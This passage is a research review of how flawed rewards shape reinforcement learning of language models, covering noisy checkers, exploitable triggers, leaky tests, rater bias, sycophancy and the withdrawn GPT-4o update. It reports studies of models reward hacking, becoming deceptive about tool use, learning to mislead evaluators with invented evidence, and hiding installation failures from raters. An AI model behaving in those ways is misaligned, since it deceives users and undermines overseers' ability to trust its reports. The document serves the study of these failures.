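Flips that covered the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips of separate attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Lv and colleagues had chosen to flip whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would only slow learning and barely affect the result. Plesner's results suggest that flipping single answers does more harm than flipping whole questions.

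The way GRPO computes advantages offers an explanation. Flipping every verdict in a group reverses all of its advantages, so if 10% of groups are flipped, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. Flipping verdicts on individual answers also makes the verdicts within a group more varied, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.24 with clean rewards and about 0.36 with individual flips, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks to about 54% of its clean size instead of 80%.

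When all 16 answers are right, their rewards are equal with or without a whole-group flip, so there is no update. But if each answer's reward flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one flips 81% of the time. If exactly one flips, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 even though it is right. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only right answers, so separate flips cause more updates that are pure noise.

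The arrangement of errors can matter even when J is the same. In a variation, Plesner and colleagues used one coin to decide whether a group's failed tests counted as passes and another to decide whether its passed tests counted as failures. With both probabilities at 50%, J is zero, as it is when a single coin decides whether to flip all the group's results. But half the time the two coins give every tested answer the same reward, so correctness doesn't affect the comparison. The best score was 0.781, compared with 0.599 for the single coin. The higher score comes from only one random seed, but it is consistent with the halved variance of the update.

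### Why some studies find much larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each answer separately and found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used Dr. GRPO with five answers per question and tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Correct rewards | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
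|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, with accuracy falling to 35.0% at a J of only 0.1. El Mansouri and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, so these losses are relative to clean training, and we cannot tell whether any model ended up worse than it was before training.

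Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between these losses and the milder results to the training setup, which had a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping.

The KL penalty is probably too weak to matter much. El Mansouri and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. Under ideal optimization, flips with a J of 0.1 would still multiply the odds of a right answer by $e^{0.1/0.01}$, or about 22,000. A model that started out right 10% of the time would end up right more than 99.9% of the time.

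In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring either of two standard forms of clipping raised accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. But the standard forms hardly changed how much accuracy fell as noise increased. When J dropped from 0.7 to 0.3, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping and by 8.4 or 9.7 points with the standard forms. The test included no runs without noise, so clipping may just improve training in general.

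A limited budget helps explain why losses grow as J falls, since training at a J of 0.1 takes roughly a hundred times as many answers. The budget doesn't explain the difference between studies. Ten passes through GSM8K with five answers per question come to about 370,000 scored answers. Plesner's runs used about 200,000 by the late evaluations, and Lv's used about 77,000 in the 150 steps shown.

How the errors are grouped explains more of the disagreement. Plesner's separate flips at 10% give a J of 0.8 and lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points. At the same J, El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 3.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.6 for Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing results with the same J and the same grouping removes most of the disagreement at low noise, even though the tasks and algorithms differ.

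The rest seems to depend on the model, not just its size. Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points at a J of 0.3, while the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. Each setting was run only once, so some of this difference may be luck. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiments with 30% of questions flipped, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed learning. But in Plesner's experiments, the same model fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with correct rewards. A model that is unstable under a perfect signal may fail with little noise, so the collapse is weak evidence that random error alone can reverse learning.

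Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model, Qwen3-4B, that predicted whether each test would pass. This judge correctly identified more than 90% of the passing tests. Qwen3-8B, trained on the judge's predictions, peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The final score was still above the starting 0.487, but far below the 0.806 that the model reached when 40% of its groups had their verdicts reversed at random.

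## Structured error that a model can learn to trigger

The judge that scored Qwen3-8B's programs presumably made mistakes that depended on the program, so training could steer the model toward programs that the judge scored wrongly. Because nobody chose those mistakes, it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Egashira and colleagues instead introduced mistakes deliberately.

### Sums with a faulty checker

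Egashira and colleagues started from two models and a perfect checker, then gave the checker one kind of error at a time. Each question was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. The table shows accuracy on 500 further questions, with one attempt at each.

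| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
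| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind a clean run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the clean result, which is a shortfall. A collapse is any run in which true accuracy eventually falls, so a collapse doesn't always cause net harm, though the "python" runs clearly did. The same pattern appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

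The starting scores depend on the sampling temperature and the number of attempts per question. At a lower temperature, which makes a model favor its most likely words, the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3%. Lowering the temperature without any training therefore gave about three-quarters of the apparent 44-point gain from the "Certainly" checker. With 16 attempts per question, the OLMo model that plateaued when trained with the 10% tolerance did worse than the untrained model, solving 70.4% of the questions compared with 75.8%.

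The models plateaued because the tolerant checker was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so most groups had equal rewards and provided no training signal. The "Certainly" model opened its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but it had little signal left to improve from. The "python" model wrote out the sum as code, which nothing executed, and then made up the output.

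### How a checker with a positive J can destroy accuracy

The collapse is surprising because the "python" checker accepts every right answer. Its J is therefore 1 minus its false-positive rate, which can't be negative on any question, so ideal reweighting could never lower accuracy. A model could also have earned full reward without losing accuracy by solving problems as usual and adding the word "python". Instead, both models learned the whole way of answering that usually goes with the word.

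Suppose a model answers in one of two ways before training.

| Way of answering | Share of answers | Right | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Ordinary working | 90% | 22% | 22% |

Overall accuracy is 20% and J is 0.88. With $B$ for the way of answering, the covariance of score and true value splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(U,V \mid B)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid B],\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid B]\big)$$

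The part within each way of answering is +0.154, and all of it comes from ordinary working, where the checker separates right sums from wrong ones. The part between the two ways is −0.014, because code scores higher than ordinary working but is right less often. The total is 0.140, which is well above zero.

But a network doesn't learn both parts equally fast. To gain from the positive part, it has to get better at arithmetic, while the negative part only requires it to begin its answers differently. If it learns the change of style more than 11 times as readily as the arithmetic, accuracy falls from the first step. This threshold drops as code becomes more common, to a little over twice as readily once half the answers contain code. When almost every answer contains code, almost every answer passes, so nothing in the rewards can reverse the change.

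The gradient condition allows for this, since it depends on how outputs share parameters, while J counts outputs one by one.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often the trigger appears before training and from its conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of sampled outputs that contain it, and let $A^*$ be the advantage computed from a perfect checker's verdicts. Then

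$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that answers containing the trigger are better than average. A negative $C(t)$ means roughly that they are right less often than the rest. Since every answer with the trigger passes, the part between ways of answering in the decomposition above is then negative. While the trigger is uncommon, the magnitude of that part grows with the trigger's frequency.

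To test the idea, they sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
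| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive advantage spread along with correct working and led to plateaus. "Let me verify" faded, leaving accuracy close to that of a clean run. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering.

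Frequency probably doesn't fully explain why the last two runs ended so differently. One phrase was only about twice as common as the other, and each phrase had a single run. Copying the prompt is also unusually easy to learn. The trend across about 60 runs supports the two-factor account, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from frequency and how much from ease of learning.

A trigger has no effect if the model never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it trained about as well with the checker that ruined the base models as with a perfect one. Triggers can also be hard for a model to learn. When the checker accepted every answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, which is close to the length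 that answers reach under clean training.

Egashira and colleagues also tested unreliable triggers. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen run fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on correct verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A better explanation is that a trigger that always works earns as much reward as a right answer, while one that works half the time earns less than doing the arithmetic once accuracy passes 50%.

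### When a lower error rate is worse

A tolerant checker accepts wrong answers above and below the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only the answers above the right one, or only those below it. The new checkers accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with them produced worse models, especially with OLMo.

If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that makes small errors is safest aiming for 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105. The one-sided tolerance gives the model an incentive to be wrong in a particular direction, whereas the two-sided tolerance only removes the incentive to be exact.

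Real checkers have tolerances too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer checkers on answers that were off by one. Three rejected every such answer. The fourth, a reference design with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, rejected them all when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. This threshold can't be seen in the checker's average false-positive rate on these answers, which was 16%. Xin did no training, but Egashira and colleagues happened to use the same tolerance when training their instruction-tuned model. Performance plateaued at that tolerance and collapsed at every larger one they tried on that model. They suspect that the model could already get nearly right answers, so rewarding those created no pressure to improve.

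### Why wrongly rejecting answers did little harm

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. This slowed training but didn't prevent it. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then learned the arithmetic.

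A checker that errs only by rejecting rewards only correct answers, so the model generalizes only from correct work. The result may also depend on how little accuracy the models had to lose. A model that is right 90% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Chinese would lose accuracy at first if this checker pushed it into Chinese. Egashira and colleagues measured only whether the sums were right, but an assistant that switches to Chinese becomes much worse for a user who reads only English.

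Unlike errors that the model can learn to trigger, some false negatives are unavoidable. If the checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model learns nothing there. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the ordinary false negatives of a rule-based maths checker lowered final accuracy from 54.5% to 51.8%.

Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the acceptance of "Certainly", with rejection taking priority wherever the two conflicted. Qwen was only delayed, because it was writing in Chinese and had no reason to use the word, while OLMo collapsed completely. Measuring each error separately would not have predicted both results.

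### Occasional access to a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues then tried alternating the faulty checker with a perfect one. Where the faulty checker alone produced a plateau, using the perfect one every tenth step turned it into a delay. With "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker every second step.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so its steps had no effect and all the learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. A few trusted verdicts can rescue a run that has stalled, but a run heading for collapse may need so many that using the faulty checker saves little.

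### Leaky unit tests

Planted triggers are convenient for experiments, but they may be easier to exploit than the errors of real checkers. The original MBPP tests that Zhang studied did much less damage, although they accept the same wrong programs every time. They inflated training reward by 8.4 points but lowered scores on new tasks by only 0.2 points. Zhang had decided before any training to count the leak as harmless on average if models trained on the original tests scored less than 1.5 points below models trained on the stricter ones.

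The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, which is well inside the margin but less reassuring because the gains were small. Both versions of the model improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set of programming problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement.

Zhang could predict where the errors would occur. In a static audit, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the stricter ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded in training that were false positives. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of all the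 false positives.

The models had opportunities to learn from them, since in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from three untrained models. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

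The most likely reason for the difference from the "python" checker is that these errors had no common trigger. On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, so the model had no single habit to generalize. The wrong programs also looked like genuine attempts, and whatever they shared with correct programs was probably worth reinforcing.

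A more capable model might find a habit that does carry over, such as writing special cases for inputs the tests are likely to use. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on only 250 short tasks. A follow-up ran two of the three model families for 800 steps, twice the original length, and found no growth in the false positives. The evidence is good for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, because the test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. Neither extension tested larger models or longer programs.

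Errors that nobody planted can cause a collapse when they share a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases. After training with this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:" with no answer. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty replies, which the judge accepted.

### Errors that speed up learning

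Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. The most familiar harmful error gives a bad output a higher score than the best output. An error can be benign because the output's score stays below the model's current average, so training still makes the output rarer. It can also be benign because the model hardly ever produces the output. An error is beneficial if it makes true value rise faster than it would with correct rewards.

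The beneficial errors are those made on mediocre outputs. Suppose the best answer to a question is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else is worth −1. The average value is −0.80. If outputs share no features, ordinary gradient steps push up the best answer at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018 (its probability times its advantage over the average) and the mediocre one at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16.

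The mediocre answer's probability therefore grows about nine times as fast, and soon takes probability away from the best one. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average value is close to 0.8. The best answer's advantage is then only about 0.2, and this is multiplied by a tiny probability, so progress almost stops. If the reward had wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer would have had a positive advantage, and the model would have moved straight toward it.

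Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost in this way has no upper limit as the best answer becomes rarer. If the best answer has initial probability $p$, reaching it takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with correct rewards and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the error. But the guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so the best answer would have to become about 8,000 times rarer for that ratio to double. The actual delay may be longer than the proof guarantees.

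They also tested the idea on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to write replies that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, while the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while with the stricter reward it learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were also exceptions in which the model learned both requirements from half points but failed with the stricter reward.

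The same theory shows how an error can do net harm even if the reward ranks the best answer first. If a bad answer is common and gets a middling score, the model can stall on it for as long as it would on a mediocre answer. If the bad answer's true value is below the starting model's average, the model performs worse during the stall than it did before training.

These effects also depend on how similar the outputs are to one another. If a mediocre answer shares features with the best one, learning the mediocre answer can help the model learn the best one, so scoring it low may remove useful guidance. If their features oppose each other, the model may never reach the best answer. An error on a rare output also may not stay harmless as training continues. The proof that such errors hardly matter covers a fixed length of training, and the probability it allows for the misjudged outputs shrinks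 exponentially with that length.

### Two misjudged states in a hundred

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how much damage a few errors can do at worst. It studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in some states the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

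If rewards can be corrupted in every possible way, no agent can do well in all worlds. For each world, there is another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it must behave the same way in both, and any true reward it gains in one world is offset by a loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case regret, its loss compared with the best possible behavior, is at least half that of the worst agent.

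Their more striking theorem assumes an easy task. The agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and only two states are corrupt. Even so, an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up in a corrupt state forever, with an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With $n = 100$, it earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, the 100 states have an average true reward of at least 0.505, so an agent that picked among them at random would earn about 50 times as much.

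An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns what an agent expects given its own beliefs, because regret here is measured in the worst case. This worst-case result doesn't imply that such cases are typical, but it shows that a low error rate guarantees nothing if an optimizer can seek out the errors.

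Part of the difficulty is that the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation that could expose a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can recover the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states. One observation from a state known to be safe is enough. Otherwise, if at most $q$ states give false observations, the agent can identify the true reward by majority vote among observations from more than $2q$ states.

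### Damage outside the trained task

In all these experiments, true value meant performance on the trained task. If a developer also cares about how the model behaves elsewhere, a flawed reward can do net harm that no test of the trained skill would detect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that Anthropic models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. This resembles the "python" result on a larger scale, since the models again learned something broader than the output that earned the reward.

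Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They gave the models programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. In most runs with the prompt, the model learned to cheat anyway. After training on the documents, both OLMo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

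Broader misbehavior was much less consistent. In the worst of the runs that relied on documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six evaluations. One evaluation, which tests whether the model will frame a colleague, accounted for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. The comparison model, which had the same training with the loopholes closed, also came to misbehave somewhat more, so the increase was not clearly significant. The increase was significant for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but training on the documents had already raised misbehavior in that model and in the largest GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved significantly less.

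*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a narrower effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. A version of the model that learned to cheat on unit tests during reinforcement learning scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive about its tool use as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

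## Systematic bias in human judgments

Raters' preferences can distort training in the same way as a faulty checker that rewards certain words. If raters like replies that agree with the user or sound confident, a model can raise its score by agreeing more or sounding surer, whether or not its answers improve. Hiring more raters doesn't remove this bias, though it does remove some other kinds of rating error.

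### Carelessness and shared preferences

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer reply A to reply B, but a fifth of all ratings come from people who click at random. A then wins 74% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A is still ahead, and with enough ratings the developer can be sure that it is. If raters share a bias, however, the bias shifts the average itself, and collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

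Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow such a shift from the raters to the trained model. Their hypothesis is that stressful working conditions lead raters to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply. If other raters split evenly, the comforting reply wins 53% of comparisons. A reward model that fits this percentage exactly gives the comforting reply a lead of

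$$\Delta U = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

Ideal training with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by $e^{\Delta U/\beta}$. The last column below is for a starting model that gives the two replies equally often.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of comforting replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 406 | 99.8% |

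At $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, a slight preference in the data becomes the model's standard behavior.

Majority voting can amplify raters' bias toward comforting replies even before training. If 101 independent raters judge the same pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the comforting reply wins about 73% of the time. With 1,001 raters, it wins about 97% of the time.

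The judgments of raters who share an employer and a schedule may also shift together. This doesn't change the average bias, but it makes it harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of the measured preference is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, which would hide a bias of 3 points.

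The harm from such a tilt depends on how close the two replies are in quality. If they are equally good, only the model's style changes. If unbiased raters would choose the better reply 70% of the time, a 3-point shift leaves it well ahead, but if they would choose it 52% of the time, the shift reverses the ranking. Even then, ideal training never lowers the average score, so it can lower true value by at most the size of the tilt, here 0.12 on the reward model's scale. This limit is reassuring only if the scale reflects how much better one reply is than another. Raters may only slightly prefer a reply with the correct dose of a drug to a friendlier one with the wrong dose, although the second is far worse.

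The numbers in this example are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and that nobody has measured how strongly preference raters' judgments correlate. Their paper describes how bias could spread but does not show that it has harmed any model.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found that human preference data tended to favor replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones. This connected the behavior to the ratings, but showing net harm also requires comparing a model before and after training on them.

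In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases sycophancy. They used a covariance identity to show that a small step of optimization toward the reward makes a model agree with a false belief more often if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model of rater preferences, this difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one.

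A kind of reply can win most comparisons and still become rarer in training. Suppose an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, exceptionally good one only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its score is about 0.1 below the corrections' average, so a small training step toward higher reward would make agreement rarer. Under strong optimization, however, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

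Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

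They then applied best-of-n selection to an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favored endorsement and fell on the others. They had measured the reward model's preference on a different model's replies, so this was a real test of the prediction. A version trained with proximal policy optimization was also more sycophantic over the whole set of questions than the version without it, so on this measure the training did net harm. The training may still have improved the model in other ways, and the questions all contained a planted mistake, unlike most real questions.

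Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would prevent the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. If every such reply scored 0.12 too high, the penalty would be 0.12. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects these endorsements, and a model might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

Some researchers suspect that bias in human ratings is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to think a reply endorsing it is correct. They haven't tested this, but feedback buttons in a chat product collect this kind of rating.

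### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025).

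OpenAI's tests before release did not measure sycophancy and did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. Those results came partly from the same kind of rating that had probably contributed to the problem, so they were not an independent check.

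This is the clearest case in which a developer decided that a deployed model was worse than its predecessor after adding a human signal. OpenAI builds each update by training a base model again, so the withdrawn version may not have been trained from the version that replaced it. The case is therefore closer to a comparison of two training recipes, one with the extra signal and one without, than to a comparison with a starting model. Several other things changed too, OpenAI published no measurements, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The evidence that the update did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the thumbs-up data caused that harm.

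### Persuasive wrong answers

A rater can also prefer a wrong answer because it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Paid evaluators then judged the outputs, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

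The time limits applied only to these evaluators, not to the training signal. For the questions, one reward model was trained on judgments from people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest unit tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

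| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments without time limits | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. Their error rate rose much more than their approval rate, so they must have both approved more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. When both versions of the model gave a wrong answer, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

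The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

This training did little harm or good to correctness, but it did net harm if true value also includes whether a user can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because people relying on the trained model accepted more errors. The experiment doesn't measure how far this training fell short of training on correct verdicts, because Wen and colleagues did not train a model on them. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have become more accurate as well as more persuasive.

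### Length, tone and eloquence

Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes produced long, lower-quality replies.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each feature of a reply, including tone and eloquence, affects a reward model's score. The study used Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of 160,800 comparisons meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the replies for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. The study tested two small reward models, one trained on the dataset and an earlier version that was not.

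Training the reward model on the human comparisons raised its reward for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered its reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. That remaining reward for eloquence could still decide which of two equally harmless replies scores higher. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone also often made the scores less consistent with human choices.

Revel and colleagues did not use these scores to train a language model. Their results show a bias that training could exploit, but not whether the result would be net harm, a shortfall or just a change of style.

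### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some errors occur because raters lack information. A person rating an AI agent may see a short log of its work but not the work itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the agent by the expected value under that belief. Training then maximizes this apparent value instead of the true value.

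When apparent value is higher than true value, the rater overestimates the agent, and when it is lower, the rater underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the agent has a higher apparent value than the reference policy and the rater overestimates it more on average.
- Overjustification means that the agent has a lower true value than the reference policy and the rater underestimates it less on average. The agent gives up real value to make its good behavior visible.

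In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1. The total is 11 if CUDA also installs and −4 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with error messages turned off. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes not being told.

A hidden failure leaves the same log as never trying to install CUDA. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees no message about it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The rater then scores silence at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. A reported failure gets −4, so hiding a failure scores better than reporting it. In the table's second case, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

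| Agent's behavior | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs drivers only | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the agent that hides errors, a failure called deceptive inflation. In the second, the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious rater would take the silence for a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that is very unlikely to succeed, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. Making raters more suspicious fixes the first failure but can cause the second.

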